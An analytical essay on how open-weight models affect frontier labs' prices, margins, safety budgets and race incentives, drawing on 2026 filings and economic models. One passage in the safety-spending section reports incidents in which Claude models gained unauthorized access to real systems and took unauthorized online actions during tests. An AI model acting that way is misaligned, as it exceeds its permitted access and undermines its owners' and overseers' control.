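The price of a million tokens from mainstream models fell by more than 90% over about 30 months, according to a Goldman Sachs index described in *Kimi K3发布后，市场预测Anthropic年底估值达1.5万亿美元的概率下跌11个百分点* (罗 and 郑, 2026). The fall was even larger after adjusting for quality, which comes closer to the price of a fixed level of ability. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, publicised the figures.

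It is hard to tell how much of this fall in prices free models caused. Better chips and software have made models cheaper to run, and closed labs have also cut prices to compete with one another. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that a computer has to read the entire model from memory to write each token, but can use that one reading to serve many customers at once. A busy host therefore has much lower costs per customer than a quiet one. If a lab cuts its price without better hardware or busier computers, the cut comes out of its gross margin.

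The cost of running a free model also depends on how busy the computers are. A company that downloads one and uses it a few times a day may pay more per task than a customer of a large host. For most customers, the relevant cost is the host's price, which includes the host's profit and any share of revenue it owes the developer. Licences that require such a share, like those for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, can therefore slightly raise the price ceiling for closed models too.

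Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to compare prices. 中财网's *Moonshot K3模型性能逼近美顶尖AI 低价震撼市场芯片股大跌* (2026) put its price at $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable 5. But Anthropic later charged $10 for Sonnet 5.5 and $20 for Opus 5.5. A model that needs more tokens or more attempts to finish a job can also cost more than its token price suggests. In 钛媒体's *Kimi K3 时刻*, analysts at Dolphin Research argued that K3 offered no advantage in value for money or speed, because Moonshot was short of computing power.

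Anthropic didn't lower the price of its most expensive model line in response. In November 2026, four months after K3's launch, Fable 5.1 still cost $50 per million tokens written, according to Sacra. Customers may have received a better model for the same money, which is effectively a price cut. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also lowered prices on new model versions and gave discounts to individual customers, which together reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

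### Usage and revenue give different answers

Open-weight models have a large share of use on some services. One is OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to models from many companies. According to 中财网, Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and LongCat 2.0, most of them open-weight, dominated its weekly rankings by July 2026.

OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, and many large companies buy directly from a lab or a cloud provider. Its rankings also count tokens, whose price varies greatly between models. In the week ending 18 August, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Anthropic's Opus 5 ninth. Sacra notes that OpenRouter itself warns that tokens don't correspond directly to users or spending.

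The closed labs look far stronger by revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 89% of AI startups' revenue by June 2026, up from an earlier count, according to a headline on The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. That figure leaves out large companies such as Google. It also doesn't capture customers' use of free models on their own computers, since they pay no AI startup for it.

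Both pictures can be accurate. Suppose free models write 60% of tokens and closed models write the other 40% at ten times the price per token. Closed models then collect 87% of the money even though free models have most of the use. The price ceiling would lead us to expect this split if customers send routine work to free models and pay more for difficult work.

The food-delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's closed models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's models for lighter ones, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. This saves DoorDash money while keeping Anthropic as a supplier.

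Application companies can go further and build their own products on a free model. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, based its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sacra points out that such a company controls its own costs and keeps its relationship with customers. Cursor also competes with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. A free model can therefore cost Anthropic revenue both when Cursor buys less computing from it and when a programmer chooses Cursor over Claude Code.

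### Why do customers stay with more expensive models?

The evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from company accounts, analysts and individual customers, so it can't cleanly separate the effects of loyalty, better results and the trouble of switching.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending roughly nine times as much, even after accounting for those who had left. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the past twelve months. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* had taken an earlier rise in the number of such customers as a sign of pricing power and loyalty.

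However, rapid growth doesn't necessarily show that customers are loyal. A company that uses ten times as much AI as last year could move half of its work to free models and still buy much more from Anthropic, so retention would look excellent.

Contracts don't seem to be the main reason customers stay. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to tie customers in by offering cheaper tokens to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years. It is accepting lower prices in return for some protection against losing those customers.

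Customers can also move quickly when they have a reason. Spellbook, a legal-software company, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, another closed lab, after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. If switching between closed labs is fairly easy, the technical work of switching can't be the main reason companies avoid free models. More likely reasons are that closed models give better results, that security rules limit companies' choices, and that companies worry about Chinese suppliers.

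Some customers are unhappy about the cost of AI. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described a finance chief whose company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. It also cited a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-recycling company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". But Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion the following quarter, so any switching was much smaller than the growth in demand.

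### The market's response to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. In independent tests, Arena.AI ranked it first in the world, while Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next day, the main stock indexes in South Korea and Taiwan fell more than 6% and Japan's fell 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). American shares fell less, with the Nasdaq 100 down about 1% and Nvidia down 1.2%. An index of chip companies lost about 10% over the week.

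These falls are weak evidence of what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, because neither company was publicly traded. Investors in chip makers were worried about demand for chips, as they had been after DeepSeek released R1. Dolphin Research also blamed a rise in Korean interest rates and political tensions, which had pushed investors to sell shares they had bought with borrowed money.

In *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, estimated that the launch had cut the estimated value of Anthropic and OpenAI by $314 billion. 罗 and 郑 report that on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, the chance that Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion by the end of the year fell from 78% to 67%. Unlike the stock indexes, this bet was specifically about Anthropic, and the drop suggests that traders saw K3 as a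 real but limited threat.

The pessimism about Anthropic didn't last. By late October, investors expected the company to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion when it went public, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). K3 clearly hadn't destroyed investors' confidence, though Anthropic's value might have been higher without it.

### Revenue and margins in 2026

Anthropic's filings for its share sale provide much more detail about its business. The first-quarter figures below are the published totals minus the later quarters.

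| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating profit | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion | About −12% |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and charitable contributions. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic had earned only about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. Even after the decline in the third quarter, it was earning more than twice that.

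Anthropic's gross margin rose even more. Kahn puts the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That is a gross margin of about 85%, the figure Palazzolo uses in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. A year earlier, the same cost was about $1.0 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, a margin of roughly 12%. The margin therefore rose by about 70 percentage points during a year in which strong free models kept appearing. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that free models have already made margins collapse.

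#### Why estimates of the margin differ

Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That now looks too low, because subtracting all of the company's computing costs, including those for research, still leaves 52% of revenue. Barclays had estimated the labs' margin on paid use at 50–65% or more, also well below 85%.

Much of the difference comes from which costs are counted as serving customers. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, and only $2.4 billion of that, just over a quarter, went to serving tokens. The rest includes training and research, which a lab must keep paying for to stay ahead of free models. An 85% gross margin therefore makes the business look more profitable than it is.

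Reported gross margins also differ because companies account differently for sales through cloud companies. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic counts the full amount that a customer pays a partner as revenue, while some other companies count only what they receive. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude, the cloud company keeps $20, and serving the customer costs $15. Anthropic has $65 left however it accounts for the sale. Its gross margin is 85% if it counts all $100 as revenue and treats the $20 as a sales expense, 81% if it counts only the $80 it receives, and 65% if it counts all $100 but treats the $20 as a cost of serving the customer.

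#### Why Anthropic's margin slipped in the third quarter

Anthropic attributes the fall in its adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15% mainly to the $5.0 billion of computing it bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. If it had paid a fifth less for that computing, its margin would have been about six points higher. The fall therefore isn't clear evidence of pressure from free models, even though K3 came out that July.

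Price cuts and discounts also had a $600 million effect. Without them, the adjusted margin would have been about 18% at the same level of use. The real effect was probably smaller, because lower prices encourage customers to use more. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have put pressure on Anthropic. Some of those competitors were closed labs, including OpenAI, which had been cutting its prices aggressively.

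Even if free models had caused the entire $600 million reduction, it would be about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. This rough limit covers a single quarter and leaves out customers who moved to free models and any prices that Anthropic had already kept low because of them.

Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to OpenAI's stronger closed models and customers' dislike of several versions of Opus, and also mentions problems with Fable's data retention rules. Free models may have contributed, but the timing of K3's release isn't enough to show that they did.

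#### OpenAI's losses

The most detailed accounts for OpenAI cover 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. In June 2026, Axios mentioned reports that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets, while Anthropic kept exceeding its own.

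OpenAI and Anthropic face the same free models, so the difference between their results must largely have other causes. OpenAI has far more users who pay nothing, and it must buy computing power for them too. Its losses are better evidence of its spending than of the effect of open weights.

#### How long can high margins last?

A shortage of computing power may be helping closed labs keep their prices up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When hosts have more customers than they can serve, they have little reason to lower what they charge for running a free model to what it costs them. In the bug-fixing example, if hosts charge $1.00 instead of $0.50, the most the closed lab can charge rises from $2.00 to $2.50. The shortage also raises the lab's costs, as Anthropic's short-term contracts show.

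This protection could weaken as companies build more data centres. Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to spend $757 billion on AI in 2026. If the supply of computing power catches up with demand, the price of running free models should fall towards cost. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that it might have to lower its token prices, and Axios expects widespread open models to put pressure on leading labs' margins.

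Anthropic's high gross margin gives it room to cut prices, but less than it might seem. If its prices had been half as high in the first half of 2026 and customers had used the same amount, its gross margin would still have been about 70%. But its revenue would have been $8.1 billion lower, turning an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion into a loss of $6.5 billion. Customers would have had to use about 2.4 times as much to restore the lost gross profit. Anthropic would also have needed more computers to handle that usage, when it was already paying extra for short-term capacity.

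## Do thinner margins reduce spending on safety?

Anthropic's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, so it hasn't yet had to fund safety work through a collapse in prices. The argument that such a collapse would shrink its safety budget has three steps: free models reduce model sellers' profits, those profits pay for safety work, and when profits fall, a lab cuts safety work before capability research, which makes its models more powerful.

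### What a lab cuts first

Suppose a lab has a gross profit of 60 and spends 57 on capability research and 3 on safety. Competition from a free model then reduces the gross profit by about 3%, to 58.

| What the lab does | Capability research | Safety | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 57 | 3 | |
| Keeps both shares the same | 55.1 | 2.9 | −3% |
| Protects capability research | 57 | 1 | −67% |
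| Protects safety | 55 | 3 | None |

The lab has lost the same 2 units of profit in every case. If it gives safety whatever is left after capability research, each 1% fall in profit takes 20% off the original safety budget, because profit was 20 times as large as that budget. At a gross profit of 57, nothing would be left for safety. But if the lab keeps safety's share of profit the same, each 1% fall in profit takes only 1% off the safety budget.

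The same rule applies when profit rises. If profit rose to 63 and the lab still spent 57 on capability research, its safety budget would double to 6. If safety gets the remainder, safety spending should therefore rise sharply when a lab does well, unless the lab spends the extra money on capability research too.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a way to estimate what a cut would do. Gan assumes that half of a lab's usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing, since the lab learns by studying the models its customers use, for example. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing. If the usual share is 5%, then

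Speed of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

When the lab in the example protects capability research, safety's share drops from 5% to 1.7%, and learning slows by about a fifth. Doubling the original share to 10% would speed learning up by about a fifth. These returns are assumptions that nobody has measured. If they are roughly right, losing two thirds of the budget would do real damage to safety research but wouldn't stop it.

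### Why safety might come last

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. As with software security, customers can't easily judge how safe a product is, and some of the harm falls on other people. A brake fault like the one that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 cars in 2018, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as drivers. Companies also have a reason to cut testing short if the first to offer a new ability gains a lasting advantage, because each extra month of testing gives a rival more time to launch first.

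Anthropic's plans give it a strong reason to keep spending on capability research. Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A lab that believes this can't cut capability research very far without giving up on its business, but it might be able to shrink its safety team without losing any sales that year.

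Anthropic can't quickly save money by buying less computing, either. Its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone are worth about $269 billion, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). But these agreements don't determine how the chips are used. Gan points out that Anthropic divides a single pool of computing among research, model development, customers and its own staff. If revenue falls short, moving chips from safety research to paying customers brings in money almost at once.

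Taking the chips from capability research instead would delay the lab only slightly. In Gan's main scenario, AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, and capability research uses half of the lab's computing. Moving one percentage point of computing from capability research to safety lengthens that period by about three days. A lab could therefore protect a small safety budget, although in a close race its managers may feel they can't spare even a few days.

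Anthropic also has some protection against shareholders who want it to cut safety spending. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If money were short, the safety budget would depend largely on what the founders wanted.

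### Who else pays for safety?

Labs have paid for much of their safety work with investors' money. Anthropic spent more than ten times its revenue on computing in 2023 and 1.6 times its revenue in 2025, according to Huxiu, so it had no profit to fund research. Mowshowitz calculates that by October 2026 it had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. OpenAI lost about $21 billion in 2025, yet its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before, Epoch AI reports.

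This weakens the link between a lab's current margin and its safety budget. Free models can still affect the budget, because investors fund labs for the profits they expect later. If investors decided that free models would take most of those profits, a lab could lose its funding while its latest accounts still looked healthy. A lab with poor margins could keep spending if its prospects were excellent.

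Customers may also pay for some safety work. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't reveal confidential data, and it will pay more if mistakes are expensive. Free competitors could even increase a lab's spending on this kind of reliability, since better results let it charge more than the free model costs to run. But the bank gains little from research that stops a stranger from using the model to design a biological weapon. When margins fall, a lab might therefore keep the safety work that helps it sell and cut the work that mainly protects other people. This could happen even if its total safety budget stayed the same.

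Some safety work is also hard to avoid, whatever the margin. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment connected them to the internet. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes the company made in the month after these reports and plans for an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. The company attributed the incidents to poor operational security, and to the models' biased reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

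Anthropic was making these changes in a quarter when its operating margin fell. A business that asks customers to trust its models with their computers can't ignore such incidents. But Anthropic did not say what the changes cost, so they may have cost very little.

Thinner margins also make each safety measure cost more relative to profit. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the lab spends $0.80 on each request. If $0.10 of that pays for a misuse filter, removing the filter at a price of $2.00 would raise gross profit from $1.20 to $1.30, or about 8%. At a price of $1.00, it would raise gross profit from $0.20 to $0.30, or 50%. The saving is ten cents either way, so a lab that only wants to maximize profit has no more reason to remove the filter at the lower price. But a lab that needs the money to pay for its next model may be much more tempted to remove it.

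Thinner margins do, however, make it cheaper to turn away dangerous customers. A lab that refuses $100 of business gives up $85 of gross profit at an 85% gross margin, but only $20 at a 20% margin. The effect could be large, because Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules or terms brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

### When more money makes the race more dangerous

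A lab could spend extra profit on building more powerful models sooner, so the budget argument's assumption that a richer lab would be safer may not hold. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines this possibility in a theory where several firms compete to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of coming first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

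If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together put a larger share into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A firm with many competitors has only a small chance of winning if it is careful, and it suffers from a catastrophe whoever causes it.

A simplified example shows why firms might join a race that they expect to leave them worse off. Suppose that the winner gains 100 if all goes well, that catastrophe costs every company 100, and that its probability is fixed at 10%. With n equally matched firms, each can expect

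0.9 × 100 ÷ n − 0.1 × 100 = 90 ÷ n − 10

If three firms race, each can expect to gain 20, but if twelve race, each can expect to lose 2.5. A firm that dropped out while the others continued would expect to lose 10, because it would still face the danger with no chance of the prize. Each firm therefore prefers to stay in, even though all twelve would be better off if nobody raced. The theory predicts worse outcomes than this example, because in it the risk of catastrophe rises as more firms join.

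Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Extra resources make AGI safer when it arrives if the number of firms is below the point at which the expected gain becomes a loss, and more dangerous if it is above that point. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and capability research.

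Free models take resources away from companies that sell models. The resulting thinner margins would make AGI more dangerous if only a few labs were in the race, but safer if there were many. In both cases AGI would arrive later, provided that the number of labs stayed the same. The argument that smaller budgets make AI less safe therefore holds only when there are few labs.

It is hard to tell which kind of market exists now. The University of Chicago article suggests that racing at an expected loss may help explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. That would put the industry above the critical number. But people who expected AI to do far more good than harm might also give such warnings while investing in it.

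The theory also gives a lab a selfish reason to pay for safety. If it can convince its competitors that it will move slowly and carefully, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A safety budget that the lab quietly cuts whenever profits fall would not convince them.

### What dearer chips do to safety

Free models may also affect safety through the price of computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study labs that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a lab's chance of winning a contest. They describe the results with two equations:

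Performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

Safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

Safety here means the odds that the lab avoids a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a probability of 90%. A and B measure how productive the lab is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as its performance rises.

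When all labs are alike, a higher price of computing makes disaster less likely only if

θ > α ÷ β

To see why, suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that higher chip prices lead a lab to halve the computing it uses for each purpose. The lab starts with odds of nine to one.

| θ | Odds after the cut | Probability of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 1.0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
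| 1.5 | 10.7 to 1 | 91% |

The lab does half as much safety work in every row. When θ is high, the lab still ends up safer because its weaker model is so much easier to make safe. A real lab might also change how it divides its computing. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this by calculating each lab's best response to the others, and the same condition held.

If free models lead more people to use AI, demand for chips should rise, and chip prices should rise too until manufacturers can make more. In the earlier example based on Cournot's theory, the chip firm raised its price from 33.3 to 50 once the model was free. Model sellers would then pay more for computing while earning less from customers. Their safety spending would probably fall, but by this theory the world would be safer if θ were high enough.

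The theory can also be applied to lower profits, although Jensen and colleagues keep the prize for winning fixed. A lab weighs its chance of winning the prize against the loss from a disaster and its computing bill. Halving the prize alone therefore leads to the same decisions as doubling both the loss from a disaster and the price of computing. Labs would act as if computing had become more expensive, which improves safety only when θ is above α ÷ β. They would also have more to lose from a disaster relative to what they could win, which should make them more careful. Thinner margins could therefore reduce both the safety budget and the risk of disaster.

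Nobody knows whether θ is high or low for today's models. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which suggests safety can keep up as models improve. But the experiment tested how models answered people, and an AI agent that can break into computer systems raises different problems. The incidents Anthropic reported in July suggest that safety may be harder to achieve in such agents, though a few incidents can't establish the value of θ.

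Free models could also hurt some labs more than others. Jensen and colleagues find that if one lab gets computing so cheaply that its competitors can't keep up, it can be careful without losing its lead, and the probability of avoiding disaster approaches 100%. A smaller discount can lower that probability, since competitors may neglect safety to keep up.

In this theory, helping a lab that takes safety only somewhat more seriously than its competitors often makes disaster more likely. Help reliably improves safety when the lab takes safety far more seriously than its competitors do and only the winner can cause a disaster. So if free models weaken a slightly more careful lab, they might do less harm than people who trust that lab would expect.

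These findings come from computer calculations for many combinations of values, not from mathematical proofs. Labs in the theory also can't join or leave the contest. The most useful lesson is that a lab's safety budget is a poor measure of safety unless we also know how powerful its models have become.

### What model sellers are known to spend

The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026. AI systems doing research themselves used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week. The estimate also leaves out salaries and the cost of checking customers' requests.

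Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on computing for purposes other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to research and safety had used 6% of it, safety computing would have cost about $390 million. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the $6.5 billion went to serving free users and Anthropic's own staff.

Using twice as much would have cost another $390 million. Anthropic could have afforded this, since it had an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion over the same six months as well as its investors' money. The small share must therefore have more to do with the company's priorities, or with a shortage of people and good experiments, than with its margin. In 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

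A shortage of money for salaries also seems unlikely. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, so paying another safety researcher takes a smaller share of its revenue.

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI far more intelligent than people. The pledge did not cover computing secured later. Epoch AI finds that the company's computing capacity tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, so a fifth of its 2023 capacity would have been only about 2% of its capacity two years later. The pledge may have covered more than that, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

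OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after less than a year, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. In October OpenAI closed the group that advised it on preparing for AGI, led by Miles Brundage, one of Askell's co-authors.

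These closures support the claim that safety can lose out to products, but not that low profits are the cause. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly in 2024, and the company raised $6.6 billion from investors in the month it closed Brundage's group. Some of the staff may also have moved to safety work elsewhere in the company, so we can't tell from the closures how much total safety spending fell.

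Independent ratings cover more companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks outside experts to grade the companies' safety practices.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

OpenAI's grade improved during 2025 despite heavy losses. Anthropic's rose slightly in mid-2025, when its gross margin was only about 12%. The grades are a rough guide, because the institute changed its questions between editions and gives credit for published policies as well as actual work. Still, they show no sign that the companies became less careful when they were short of profit.

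A lab's reputation for spending on safety doesn't closely follow its profits, either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes a common belief among safety researchers that Anthropic devotes the largest share of its resources to safety, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind at roughly the same level. Yet Google is very profitable, while OpenAI makes large losses. The essay compares this ranking with what each lab publishes, but publications can overstate the share of safety work if labs keep more of their capability research secret than of their safety research.

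None of this evidence shows safety spending rising or falling with margins. It can't rule out a connection either, because no lab has published its safety spending regularly enough to compare with its accounts. The rise in Anthropic's margin, about 70 percentage points in a year, would have been a good test, but an estimate of safety's share for one week in July 2026 can't show whether that share grew with the margin.

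Anthropic seems to regard competition as a stronger influence on how it uses its computing power. The company wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if labs coordinated on the pace of development. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can check such figures over time.

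## Do free models speed up or slow down the race?

Free models can slow AI development by making a lead over competitors less profitable. They can also speed it up by helping new companies enter the market and pushing established labs to replace their models sooner. Economic theory explains when each effect would be stronger, but experiments and release dates offer only weak evidence of which one is.

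### The value of a short lead

In the earlier bug-fixing example, a lab's model succeeds on 90% of tasks worth $10 each, while a free model succeeds on 75%. If the lab trains a new model that succeeds on 95%, it can charge $0.50 more per task. The increase would be the same if the free model succeeded on 85%. A better free model therefore doesn't by itself make the lab's next improvement less valuable.

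The value of the improvement depends on how long free models take to match it. Suppose the lab handles 100 million of these tasks a month and the new model costs $300 million to train. If free models stay where they are for eight months and then catch up, the extra $0.50 per task brings in $400 million, which more than covers the training cost. If they catch up after four months, it brings in only $200 million.

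A short lead over free models reduces the reward for each new model, but it also makes new models more necessary. Once a free model also succeeds 90% of the time, customers will pay the lab no more than the $0.50 that the free model costs to run. The lab spends $0.80 on each request, so it must then release something better or lose the business.

Free models also make it easier to become a developer. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that published weights let organisations with less money study and build on them. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the number of companies creating open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number creating closed ones. But many of these companies aren't trying to build the most capable model. Cursor's tool based on Kimi K2.5, for example,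 puts pressure on Anthropic's sales but doesn't threaten its technical lead.

### When will a lab accept another month of delay?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the size of the prize and the number of competitors in one formula. In its model, several labs are developing AI that could cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Going slower gives safety research time to reduce the danger, but delays the lab's reward and makes a rival more likely to win the market.

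A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the hazard that a month removes is at least

Nr + k(N − 1)P ÷ (P + NB)

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth if it arrives a month later.
- k measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's chance of winning.
- P is the prize for commercial leadership, which only one lab receives.
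- B is the value that every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whoever wins.

Gan calls the result a hurdle. The hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A total hazard of 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The formula uses the amount by which the total hazard would fall if every lab took the extra month.

Gan's main scenario has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a k of 0.075 and a prize three times as large as B. With these numbers, a month of delay costs a lab 2.75% of its expected earnings. Waiting longer for the money accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and a lower chance of winning the prize accounts for the other 2.5. The lab's own models produce a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes a third of what a delay by all three labs would remove. The lab will therefore wait only if a month is worth at least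 three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

If a rule held the labs to a common pace, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. One of them would win the prize at any speed, so rushing would only bring the industry its income earlier. If the labs race, Gan's path to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, it takes 69 months and the probability is 6%.

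Gan takes the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is a judgement, and many researchers would put it much lower. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the hurdle for three racing labs falls to 1.7%, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule.

The formula can show what happens when free models change the prize or the number of labs. Gan calculated the hurdles for the larger prize in the table below. The last column uses the same formula with a prize one third as large and everything else unchanged.

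| Number of labs | Hurdle if P = 3B | Hurdle if P = B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 5.5% |

If free models cut the prize by two thirds and brought a fourth lab into the race, the hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 5.5%. Nine labs would have to compete for the smaller prize to bring the hurdle back to 8.3%. The smaller prize could slow the race considerably. In Gan's own test of it, three labs cut the share of computing they devote to capability research from 50% to 8.4%, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%.

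However, free models may reduce B as well as P. If both shrink in the same proportion, the hurdle doesn't change, because winning is still worth just as much relative to losing. If B halves and P stays the same, a lab has less to fall back on and more reason to gamble on winning, so the hurdle for three labs rises to about 10.8%, higher than for four labs in the original scenario.

Free models reduce P if they catch up with the leader quickly, and they reduce B if they mainly hurt the labs behind it. There is some reason to expect the second, because a leading lab can still charge a lot for difficult work that no free model can do, while a lab whose model is barely better than a free one can charge almost nothing extra. Anthropic's gross margin of about 85% suggests that free models hadn't yet taken away much of the reward for being near the front. Free models could therefore be making the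 race more intense, even though they reduce the industry's total profits.

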